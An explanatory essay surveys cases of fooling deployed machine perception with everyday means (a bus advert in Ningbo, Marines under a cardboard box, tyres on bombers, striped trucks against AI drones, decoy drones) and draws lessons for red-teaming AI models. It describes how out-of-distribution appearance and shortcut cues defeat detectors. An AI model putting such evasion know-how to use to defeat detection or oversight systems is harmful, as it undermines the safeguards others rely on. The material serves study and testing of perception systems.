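# Low-tech physical deception of deployed machine perception, and its lessons for red-teaming

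## What counts as low-tech deception of a machine

In November 2018 a police camera at a crossing in the Chinese city of Ningbo captured the face of Dong Mingzhu, chair of the air-conditioner maker Gree, from an advertisement on the side of a moving bus. A large street screen displayed Dong as a jaywalker, although she was not at the crossing, Li reported in *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*.

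The camera in Ningbo was fooled by accident, but people elsewhere fool perception systems on purpose with paint, cardboard, make-up, props and printed signs, usually without knowing how the software works. A perception system consists of sensors and the software that turns their readings into labels, positions or decisions. Such systems steer cars, estimate ages, match faces and pick out military targets. A deployed system is one that customers, police, platforms or armed forces use, rather than a prototype or a research model.

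Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, look for weaknesses by red-teaming, which means having people or programs try, with the owner's consent, to make a system fail. If people with a marker pen and a cardboard box can find failures that a camera's engineers missed, lay red-teamers (testers without training in machine learning or security) might find failures in a frontier model too.

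### From the sensor to the decision

Machine perception starts with a sensor, such as a camera, which records light, or a lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A deception can work at this stage by changing what reaches the sensor. If someone stands behind a sheet of cardboard, the camera records the cardboard instead of the person, and no later software can recover the person from the image.

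Software then interprets the recording. A detector marks where objects are, usually by drawing a box round each, and a classifier assigns a label such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". Face recognition also compares faces with stored ones. Each output typically carries a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the system acts on it. With a low threshold, the system misses few real pedestrians but also reacts to more pictures of pedestrians. Most low-tech deceptions work at this stage, using appearance to push a real object's score below the threshold or a fake object's score above it.

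Detectors can mistake pictures of objects for real ones because their training data does not separate the two. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on a full-access study of deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. They point out that the large labelled image collections do not mark printed or projected objects as different from real ones. A detector trained on such a collection has no examples to learn the difference from, so it treats a picture of a face on a bus as a real face.

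Many systems work on video, where a tracker links the detections in one frame to those in the next, so the system may ignore a label that appears in only one frame. Evtimov and colleagues saw predictions flicker when they tested physical objects that researchers had designed by calculation to fool a model. In some frames the prediction came close to what the attacker wanted, and in others the effect vanished. They suggest treating such flicker as a possible sign of an attack. That would probably help less against a life-size photograph of a person, which looks like a person in every frame. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on driverless-car perception, also cites work on hijacking the trackers themselves, alongside attacks on lane detection and lidar.

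A decision rule turns labels and positions into actions, such as braking if a pedestrian is in the lane or recording an offence if a known face crosses on red. In the systems Evtimov and colleagues examined, vulnerabilities often came from the programmed logic that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them. When one model failed to reject an invalid input, the models after it processed data outside the range they were built for.

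In some systems, a human operator confirms an alarm or a match as a last step. The operator may catch the machine's error, or may make the same error if the trick also fools people. In Ningbo, the police deleted the record, but only after the screen had shown Dong's face in public.

Because of the later stages, a trick can succeed at the model level, by changing one model's output as intended, and still fail at the system level, where only the whole product's final behavior counts. A reported attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted) means little unless the reader knows which level it describes. The number of tries also matters, since Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every component thoroughly.

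### The definition and its limits

Low-tech deception is a deliberate physical change to a scene that causes a perception system to give a wrong output. The person making the change uses everyday means and computes nothing from the model.

The clause about computing excludes gradient attacks, in which someone uses the model's own mathematics to compute the change to an input that most increases the model's error. Researchers have put patterns computed this way on glasses frames and road-sign stickers, so the finished object may cost almost nothing. The attack is still high-tech because designing it takes knowledge of machine learning and either the model's internal parameters or a great many queries to estimate the gradient. Trying on a few hats to see which one defeats the camera counts as low-tech because it involves no computation.

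The word "deliberate" excludes accidental errors. On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reported several injuries. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, gives a figure of up to nine. The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. Nobody had arranged these ordinary features of the street to mislead a robot, but a would-be deceiver can still learn from such accidents.

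Jamming or breaking a sensor is a different kind of interference from deception. Jamming floods the sensor with a competing signal, and a smashed or covered lens delivers no picture, so the software lacks a usable recording. In a deception, the software has a good recording but misinterprets it. This matters to defenders because a system can check whether its camera works and stop safely if it does not, while a deceived system may give no sign that anything is wrong.

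Exploiting a cautious decision rule is harder to separate from deception. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless car just to make it stop. The software correctly detects a person, and the car brakes as its designers intended. The stop is a nuisance, but it doesn't meet the definition of deception, which requires an output that misstates what is in the scene or follows from such a misstatement. Preventing such stops, if possible, would require a different decision rule rather than better perception.

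Security engineers use a threat model to describe what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The low-tech deceiver knows little about the software and can change only the scene. Evtimov and colleagues judged such unsophisticated attacks to be more probable in practice than computed ones and just as hard to defend against. They based that judgement on access few outsiders get, but they named no product and gave no count of attacks, so it remains an informed opinion.

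### Hiding, decoys and disguise

Hiding makes a real object go undetected or unrecognised, as when US Marines approached an experimental detector under a cardboard box. A decoy is an object, picture or signal meant to make a system report something that is not there; an inflatable tank is the traditional example. Disguise makes a person or thing pass for one of a different identity, age or kind, as when a teenager gets through an age check as an adult.

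Biometrics specialists use the term "presentation attack" for showing a sensor a false sample, such as a mask, a photo or a face altered with makeup. The term refers to the method, whatever the attacker's aim. A mask may hide its wearer, if a face-recognition camera fails to match them with anyone on a watchlist, or disguise them, if the camera matches them with somebody else.

### Why trained models fail on such things

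Engineers train a model to recognise cows by giving it labelled pictures, rather than by writing down what a cow looks like. Training produces some rule that separates the cows from everything else in those pictures, but the rule may work poorly on anything new.

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the examples the model was trained on, as a cow on a beach might be. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that classify cows well on grassland but fail when the cow is somewhere unexpected.

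A shortcut feature is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. In the standard example, from medicine, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate, using little information from the lungs.

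The two ideas often apply to the same failure. The cow on the beach is unfamiliar, and it also lacks the grass that had served as a shortcut for "cow". A network can also make the opposite error. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network may label a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Someone could try to hide an object by removing the cue, or build a decoy by supplying it.

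Ordinary testing misses this because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on a simple task, telling stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when location no longer indicated the category, because it had learned location rather than shape. Tests using only the original arrangement could not have shown which rule it was using. The same paper argues that larger datasets do not make shortcuts disappear, though it dates from 2020, when networks were far less capable than today's frontier models.

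A deceiver can fool a model without knowing which cue it relies on, and success alone does not reveal the cue. To identify it, someone has to change the suspected cue while keeping the rest of the scene constant, which people who fool cameras in the street rarely do.

### Four questions to ask of every case

Another consideration is whether the system was deployed. Ningbo's was, since police used it to shame real pedestrians in public. The Marines' detector was experimental, and an experimental system may lack the second sensor, the tracker or the human operator that a finished product would have. Fooling one is therefore weaker evidence about the product than about the model.

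Cases differ in whether anyone observed the failure or only inferred it. The Ningbo screen showed the wrong person, a photograph of the screen circulated online, and the police admitted the mistake. When a car brakes beside a billboard, a passer-by sees the braking but has to infer the reason for it, and the logs that could confirm the inference normally belong to the company.

To rule out other explanations, a tester would ideally show the system the same scene with and without the trick, several times, in the same light and at the same distance. Nobody did this in Ningbo, but the circumstances nearly make up for it. Dong "wasn't there at all", as the South China Morning Post put it, so the advertisement is the only plausible source of the face. The Tallinn accident is less clear. Starship named several causes together, the public reports do not separate their effects, and the company has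 an interest in which of them people believe.

Does the failure persist after updates? Ningbo's traffic police promised a complete upgrade, but Engadget (2018) found it unclear what they could have done about this problem, and without a retest the promise doesn't show that it was fixed. Starship sent its robots around the junction while it investigated, which did not necessarily involve changing the software. Evtimov and colleagues explain why repairs may be slow. Other code often depends on a model's outputs having a certain form, so firms may have to run old versions beside new ones, and known weaknesses can persist for long periods. They add that retraining on the new examples can often fix a specific weakness, but attackers then move on to something else. An old case is therefore poor evidence about a current product, and even a successful repair is poor evidence that similar tricks no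 longer work.

### Two hard examples

Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people in San Francisco to place traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis, which made the cars stop. One organiser said in an interview carried by KQED that the group thought it "a funny image that could captivate people". The participants acted deliberately, used an everyday object, and computed nothing from a model.

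Press accounts conflict on whether the car's software produced a wrong output. A radio report on LAist said that the cone confuses the car's sensors, which could mean deception if, for example, the software reported a closed road ahead. The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon* said that the cone keeps the roof-mounted cameras and lidars from working properly, which would make it sensor obstruction. The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones* said that any relatively large object on the hood has the same effect. If so, the software most likely detects the object correctly and then follows a cautious rule, which is not deception. LAist reported that neither of the two operators, Waymo and Cruise, answered questions about the cause. The cone is therefore a borderline case that probably falls just outside low-tech deception.

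The advertisement fails a different part of the definition, the intent to deceive a machine. John McDermid, a software expert at York who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles, described a driverless car that made an emergency stop for life-size film actors pictured on the side of a bus. If the account is right, the software did report people who were not there, but the advertiser wanted to sell cinema tickets, so the error was accidental, like the one in Ningbo. The same picture would be a decoy if someone parked it by the road to stop cars, even though the camera would record the same image.

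The story is weak evidence. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* takes it from The Telegraph and does not name the company. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names Waymo in its headline but acknowledges that McDermid never mentioned Waymo and did not say when the stop happened. Without a date or a maker, nobody can tell whether the car was a prototype or in service, or whether later software would still brake for the advert.

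## Hiding from detectors with cover, paint and unfamiliar shapes

### Eight Marines and a robot

The story of the Marines and the cardboard box comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, heard it from Phil Root, an Army officer who had managed robotics programmes at DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA wanted a system that could recognise people in complicated urban surroundings and sense when someone was approaching a squad. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines walked around in front of a robot for six days to provide training data.

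On the seventh day, Root set up a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot before it detected them. Eight tried, and Root recalled that "not a single one got detected". Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Another two approached under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. One stripped a fir tree and walked behind it with only "his smile" showing, according to a passage from the book quoted by the technology site Futurism. Neither Task & Purpose nor Futurism describes how the other three avoided detection.

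The box's success is the least surprising, since it hid the people inside from the camera. A more general system might have reported a box crossing open ground, but a detector whose only category is "person" could not. The two somersaulting Marines are a more informative case because nothing covered them. The camera presumably had their whole bodies in view, and the software still failed to report a person.

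According to Scharre, DARPA had trained the AI on people walking, so it did not recognise out-of-distribution movement such as a Marine somersaulting. Root told Scharre that people are harder to recognise than vehicles. A tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. Six days of walking covered only a small part of that range.

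This is plausible, but the game was not a controlled test. Neither retelling includes the detection rate for Marines who walked up to the robot normally on the same day. If the detector had missed them too, because of a fault or a threshold set too high, the somersaults would not explain the result. Sending in a few Marines walking normally between the other attempts would have shown whether the detector was working.

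Task & Purpose attributes the system to Squad X, a DARPA programme that equipped infantry squads with robots and sensors. This is probably right, but Root's official DARPA biography, *Philip Root*, also lists a programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy, whose name fits the urban part of Scharre's description.

Futurism calls the date of the game unclear. Root joined DARPA in 2017, according to Federal Computer Week (2019), and the biography says that in June 2019 Root left the office that ran Squad X. The game therefore probably took place between 2017 and the middle of 2019. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes a first week of tests with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, and DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes another round there in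 early 2019. A week would fit six days of walking and one day of the game. But neither announcement mentions the game, and a fir tree would be unusual on a range in the Mojave Desert, so the game may have happened elsewhere.

The robot was a prototype. In the 2019 exercises, the contractors were still testing ground and aerial vehicles with a mixture of live and simulated equipment, including cameras and ground radar. The retellings do not specify which sensors the robot in the game carried. If it relied on a camera alone, a finished system with radar might still have detected something approaching, even without recognising it.

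The account rests entirely on Root's recollection. A university magazine article (WashU, 2023) also retells it, but all the retellings draw on Scharre's book, so they add no independent support. The story is more credible because Root ran the programme and had little reason to make it look foolish. DARPA's announcements from the period focus on successes, such as robots that located enemy positions before the enemy could detect the squad. The failure became widely known only when Scharre's book appeared several years later, and other failures of this kind may never become public.

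Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result does not indicate what AI could do in 2023, though he expects there will always be such edge cases. The retellings mention no second game with a retrained detector. More varied training data would probably have enabled the detector to recognize somersaulting Marines, but it might not have helped against whatever they tried next.

### Tyres on bombers

In 2023 Russian crews began covering valuable aircraft with old tyres. A satellite image from 28 August shows a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and upper fuselage. Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked the base many times, though it is about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Later pictures show tyres on other types of aircraft, including the Su-34 combat jet, as reported in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile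 Seekers* (2024).

The War Zone argued that the tyres were more likely a defence against image-matching seekers than the crude armour against drones that some observers took them for. These seekers find a target by comparing camera images with a library of stored images. They emit no signal that would reveal them, and radio jamming does not affect them, so a defender has reason to change how the target looks. Ukraine was acquiring cruise missiles with infrared imaging seekers at about the same time. The timing fits The War Zone's reading but does not prove it.

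In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a think-tank event on AI that with tyres on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone reported this as confirmation of Russia's motive for putting tyres on its aircraft. The remark is better evidence about vision models than about Russian intentions, because Moore offered it as a "classic unclassified example" in a discussion of models and data sets. In the reported remarks, Moore did not name a missile, a particular model or a failed attack, or quantify the difficulty the tyres cause.

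Moore was talking about trained models, and a seeker that compares images with a stored library may work differently. The same tyres make an aircraft look unlike the trained model's examples and unlike the seeker's stored images. To recognise the aircraft with the tyres on, the seeker might need only a new reference picture, whereas a trained model would need many labelled examples and another round of training.

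Moore's main concern was how long the repair takes. She wanted military users to be able to label new pictures themselves as soon as they noticed that an opponent had changed an aircraft's appearance, and have a model retrained on those pictures. If retraining takes six months, she argued, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. The side with the model would then spend "inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain".

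This is a stronger case than the Marines' game in one respect, because both the aircraft and the missiles were in service. But the satellite images show only the tyres, and their effect on missiles is an inference. Measuring it would require attacks with the same weapon on covered and uncovered aircraft, and no such comparison is public. A missile can miss because of air defences or a navigation error, and one that flies to fixed coordinates does not need to recognise an aircraft. It is also not publicly known whether Ukraine or its suppliers updated any seeker in response. The tyres did not fool human analysts, who picked out the bombers in commercial satellite pictures.

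### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of boldly striped Russian trucks began to circulate. Ukraine was then using cheap drones to attack Russian supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of them, the Hornet, is a one-way attack drone made by the US company Swift Beat. It costs about $5,000 to $10,000 and first saw combat that spring, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv’s Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* (2026). The broadcaster RFE/RL describes a reported "choose-and-forget" mode, in which an operator selects an object, possibly one the AI has flagged, and the drone flies into it.

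In *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, Khomenko relayed a report of 30 May about a KAMAZ truck painted black and white. Two days later, in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) described images of KAMAZ and Ural trucks in at least two designs, one with roughly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls, both covering most of the vehicle's exterior. RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might show the patterns were already evolving. But both designs had appeared by 1 June, so they may equally be the work of different units painting at the same time. The photographs do not show how many trucks were painted this way.

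The Russian article *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (www1.ru, 2026) presented the paint as a countermeasure to the Hornet's optical systems, and pro-Russian bloggers gave similar explanations. These are not official statements, but they make the motive for the paint easier to establish than the motive for the tyres.

Many observers called the paint dazzle camouflage, after the geometric patterns that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. The comparison only partly fits. A submarine crew had to estimate a ship's speed and heading from visual cues, such as the height of its masts, before they could aim. Dazzle made this harder without hiding the ship, as Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University explained in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report. A drone that can correct its course all the way to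 the target needs such an estimate less. If the stripes work against drones, they probably do so earlier, by keeping the software from recognising the truck.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the classifier was trained on. RFE/RL suggested that a model trained on pictures of Russian military vehicles could easily come to rely on forest green and the letter Z, the symbol of the invasion. Both would be shortcut features that paint can remove.

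Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, pointed out that military developers also keep their models narrow on purpose. If they train a model on military buses, they do not want it to generalize to school buses. This protects civilians, but it may also make the model easier to evade, because it is more likely to miss a military truck that looks unusual.

Humphreys expected any one design to work only briefly. He said the classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and start the cycle again. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative behind many of the country's battlefield innovations, replied that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and "we are continuously adapting too". The spokesperson would not discuss specifics, so it is unclear whether the paint caused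 Ukrainian developers a serious problem or one they hardly noticed.

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, denied on 3 June that the paint had any effect. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as", he said, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). Kolesnyk knows the weapons, but a wartime commander has good reason to tell the enemy that a countermeasure is useless. He was also talking about whether drones can destroy a painted truck, which they might well do even if the paint slows the software's detection of it.

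Russian bloggers' doubts about the paint deserve some weight because they run against their own side's interest. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) collected several. The channel Military Informant thought the paint unlikely to affect current algorithms but said that only use in practice would settle the question. Another channel, Two Majors, mocked the idea that the paint could help. The blogger Kirill Fedorov considered it useless against a drone under manual control.

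Two Majors also reported an informal test in which the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok easily recognised the truck and noticed its camouflage. This shows that a large general-purpose model can recognise the truck despite the paint, at least in the picture or pictures the channel tried. It is weaker evidence about the Hornet, whose software presumably has to run on modest hardware and pick out vehicles from moving video taken at a distance. Two Majors asserted that the Hornet's more primitive vision would also recognise the truck, but the published account describes no test of that.

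The painters may not be able to test it either. Russian forces have captured and dismantled a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. Unless they have obtained the software some other way, they have to guess at patterns and judge them by which trucks come back. This is slow and unreliable, since a truck may also come back because no drone was on that stretch of road.

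Loss figures do not show whether the paint helped. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that the Ukrainian General Staff counted 483 Russian trucks destroyed on 30 May, 524 on 31 May and 384 on 1 June. The three-day average was more than five times the daily average since February 2022. The paint appeared during these very heavy losses, which may be why crews tried it, but the counts come from one side in the war and do not separate striped trucks from plain ones. Even separate counts could mislead, because if crews painted the trucks that used the most dangerous roads, striped trucks might suffer higher losses even if the paint helped.

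Later coverage added explanations but no test results. In June, Humphreys's group, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, published *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Its title presents the effect as a fact, but the text repeats the reasoning he had given RFE/RL. The laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), published in July, is more cautious, saying that an AI that meets a striped truck "may not realize what it is looking at". Neither page reports a trial with a real drone, or even with photographs of the same truck before and after painting.

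### Operators, heat and retraining

The paint can interfere with only some stages of an attack on a truck. The drone's software, or a person watching its video, first has to find the truck. An operator then decides whether to strike, and the drone flies to the target. Newdick thinks the Russians mainly hope to avoid detection during an autonomous search. The stripes do little once an operator is looking at the truck, because, as Humphreys said, "a human can easily detect the disguise". Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike.

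Some drones don't need to recognise their target during the final approach. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, described a demonstration at a Ukrainian test range earlier that year. The pilot locked onto a target and let go of the controls, and simple software with no sophisticated machine learning kept the drone centred on the same patch of pixels until it hit. A tracker like this doesn't use a learned model of what trucks look like, so it can't fail because a truck looks different from those in its training data.

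This may be why Humphreys and Kolesnyk disagree less than they seem to. The paint could make software less likely to flag a truck without protecting it once a person has chosen it as a target.

Operators are a weaker safeguard, however, if the software decides what they look at. RFE/RL noted that the choose-and-forget mode could let one person oversee several drones at once. That person might examine the objects the software flags and only glance occasionally at the rest of the video, and so could miss a striped truck that anyone looking at it would recognise. The paint would then be more useful the more drones each operator oversaw. Humphreys's laboratory expects AI to do more of the work soon, and such tactics to spread as a result.

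Thermal cameras also limit the benefit of paint, because they record the heat of the engine and body rather than the colours of the surface. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on thermal detection. Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both ordinary and thermal cameras, and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, pointed out that much depends on how the software combines them. The heat can give the truck away if a detection by either camera is enough to alert the operator, but if the software requires detections from both, fooling one camera is enough to hide the truck.

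How much protection remains after that depends on how fast the developers can retrain. Moore gave six months as a warning about slow organisations, not as an estimate for Ukraine. Newdick noted that developers can train algorithms rapidly in a digital environment, so they may not have to wait for thousands of photographs from the front. They could also generate images of trucks in many invented patterns and train on those in advance. If the model then learned to recognise trucks by shape, whatever their surface, repainting them would help the Russians little. If it learned only the particular patterns, the Russians could paint new ones and the developers would have to retrain again. Newdick leaves open how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns.

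Bold stripes also make a truck much more conspicuous to people, so Newdick thinks they are worthwhile only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, either directly or through a drone's camera. He adds that developers could train a drone's software to look for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it, and the paint would then make the truck easier for the drone to find.

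A model that learns to associate the stripes with military trucks has acquired a new shortcut feature, and it may react to anything that looks like them. Marijan gave the examples of a logo on a civilian vehicle and something printed on a building. The risk is serious because the drones attack trucks on roads that civilians also use. The operator who authorises each strike might catch such an error if the video is clear enough and there is time to look.

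Even a small or brief effect could make the paint worthwhile for Russia. Marijan described the tactic as part of a war of attrition, in which each side tries to accumulate small advantages and make the other waste resources. Paint is cheap, and if it forces Ukrainian developers to spend a few weeks collecting and labelling images, it has helped Russia even if it never saves a truck. Brave1 has not disclosed whether the developers had to do this.

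### Clothing with computed patterns

Researchers and clothing designers have published or sold garments with printed patterns meant to hide the wearer from person detectors. Many of these patterns come from gradient attacks, so they don't count as low-tech deception, though a pattern that a designer drew by eye would.

In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, gave the example of a sticker with a computed pattern that could make software overlook a tank or mistake it for a school bus. A shirt printed with such a pattern applies the same idea to a person.

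A computed pattern exploits weaknesses in the model or models its designer used. Someone wearing it in public usually doesn't know which detector the cameras run, or whether the operator has replaced that detector since the garment was made. The pattern may still work if the current detector shares those weaknesses, but the wearer cannot count on it.

A maker's own demonstration is therefore weak evidence, especially if it uses the detector the pattern was designed to fool. A more useful test would use a different detector and be run by someone with no stake in the product. The tester would also film the same person on the same walk in a plain shirt, because a detector may miss people at that distance or in that light anyway. The flicker that Evtimov and colleagues saw with computed objects is some evidence from outside the garment trade. Cloth that folds and turns with its wearer is unlikely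 to do better, and a tracker can bridge short gaps in detection.

Turek said that a DARPA programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception had built defences against both computed noise in sensor data and physical attacks such as stickers, and had released open-source tools. Such defences could make clothing with computed patterns less effective. They would not necessarily have helped the robot in Root's game, because a detector trained to resist computed patches may not have been trained on images of people turning somersaults.

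## Decoys that make a machine see what is not there

A decoy may need to pass for the real thing only once, long enough for someone to decide to fire at it or for a driverless car to brake for a false road sign, whereas a hidden truck has to stay unrecognised for as long as a drone is looking for it. A decoy can also succeed without being believed, by taking up the defenders' time. An air-defence crew that spends two minutes working out that a drone is harmless loses time it needed to deal with the armed drone flying beside it.

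Defenders who must not miss a real weapon have to keep their detection threshold low, which makes them easier to fool with decoys. Raising the threshold would make real weapons easier to hide.

### Unarmed drones among armed ones

Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its attacks on Ukraine since 2024, according to Édouard Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The two main types are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a reflector that gives them nearly the same radar echo as the Shahed attack drone. In November 2024, Ukraine's military intelligence said the decoys were meant to overload air defences (Kyiv Independent, *Russia uses cheap decoy drones to overload Ukraine's air defense*).

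Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, said in the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* that some of these drones look "knocked together by some schoolchildren", but that Ukrainian radars cannot distinguish them from a Shahed in flight. The decoy therefore works partly by fooling a machine. The radar measures the echo correctly, but the echo no longer shows which drones are armed. Ihnat did not say how much of the sorting after that is done by software and how much by the crew.

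Ukrainian officials usually estimate that about half of the drones launched are decoys. Ihnat gave that figure in February 2025 (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). Interfax-Ukraine reported 728 drones in the attack of 9 July 2025 (*Occupiers increase drone attacks using decoys*, 2025). Ihnat said that only a little over 300 were Shaheds (Censor.NET, 2025, *There were about 300 "Shaheds" today, rest are decoy UAVs*), which makes the decoy share nearly 60 per cent. RBC-Ukraine reported that about half of the 810 drones launched on 7 September were decoys (*Half of drones that attacked Ukraine overnight were Shaheds*). By late October, Ihnat's estimate was 40 per cent (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*).

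These figures come from one side in the war, and mostly from one spokesman. Ihnat introduced the July figure by saying "Let's ease the tension a little bit", so he had a reason to stress how many drones were harmless. Outside analysts have trouble checking the figures because, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) found, the decoys make the true number of Shaheds hard to establish. A count published the next morning is also weak evidence of how well the crews could tell decoys from Shaheds during the night.

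Some Gerberas carry explosives or do reconnaissance, Ihnat has said. A crew that correctly identifies a Gerbera therefore cannot safely ignore it.

### What a decoy costs the defender

According to Maurin, a decoy drone costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. A defender who fires one $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker. With a $3 million missile, the defender spends 300 times as much.

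More generally, the ratio is pnI/D, where D is the price of a decoy, I is the price of an interceptor, p is the share of decoys that the defenders fire at, and n is the number of interceptors they use on each of those. Better classification lowers p, but with one $500,000 missile per engagement, the defenders break even only if p falls to 2 per cent, meaning that they recognise and ignore 98 of every 100 decoys.

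A cheaper interceptor changes the result much more. Maurin gives a price of $2,500 for the Sting, a Ukrainian drone that destroys other drones. At that price, the defenders could use four Stings on every $10,000 decoy and break even. The roughly 405 decoys of 7 September cost Russia at most about $4 million. Using one $500,000 missile on each would have cost some $200 million, and using one Sting on each would have cost about $1 million. Neither figure is an estimate of what Ukraine spent, since it also jams drones and uses other weapons. The price of a Sting also leaves out the crew and the radar, and $10,000 is an upper limit for the decoy. If a decoy costs $2,000, even a single Sting is more expensive.

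Prices also don't reflect all of the damage. An interceptor fired at a foam drone cannot be used against a cruise missile an hour later, and a factory may need months to build a replacement.

Ukraine began using interceptor drones on a large scale in 2026. According to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted fell. The Sting's favourable figures may therefore hold only against slow drones. The weekly totals in the same article also combine armed drones with decoys, so a high interception rate can partly reflect hits on decoys that would have done no damage.

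Maurin thinks decoys should also target the software that sorts radar and camera signals. A successful decoy would give the software a false picture, and a failed one might still use up an analyst's attention or the classifier's capacity. Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". The deception Maurin observed while serving in a Ukrainian command post in January 2025 fooled people rather than software, when a fake radio call drew two Russian soldiers out of a bunker. Maurin has since founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the proposal, which makes the admission that its effect is unobserved more credible.

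The idea that a rejected decoy still wastes attention is more convincing for people than for software, because a classifier can usually score one more object with almost no extra computation, while a person watching a screen needs time to examine it. The effect would be large if the software passed doubtful cases to a few human reviewers, and small if it could settle them alone. Maurin also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake, so a decoy may work best when it is new.

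### Wooden rocket launchers

In the summer of 2022, Ukraine put out wooden replicas of HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher that was then hitting Russian depots from 50 miles away. That August, the Washington Post reported that the replicas had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles after a few weeks in the field. Published estimates of a Kalibr's price run from $1 million to $6.5 million, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024). Ten missiles would have cost Russia $10 million to $65 million.

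The Post's reporters saw photographs of the replicas and interviewed American and Ukrainian officials, but the missile count comes from one anonymous senior Ukrainian official. A US diplomat said Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent, and the Pentagon said all of those sent were accounted for. Russia's claims are consistent with strikes on replicas, but also with exaggeration.

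Footage from both sides shows the same dummy tank. In June 2023, Russian channels circulated a video of a drone apparently blowing up a Ukrainian tank. In a later Ukrainian video described by the BBC, a laughing soldier points at the burning wreckage and says, "They've hit my wooden tank!"

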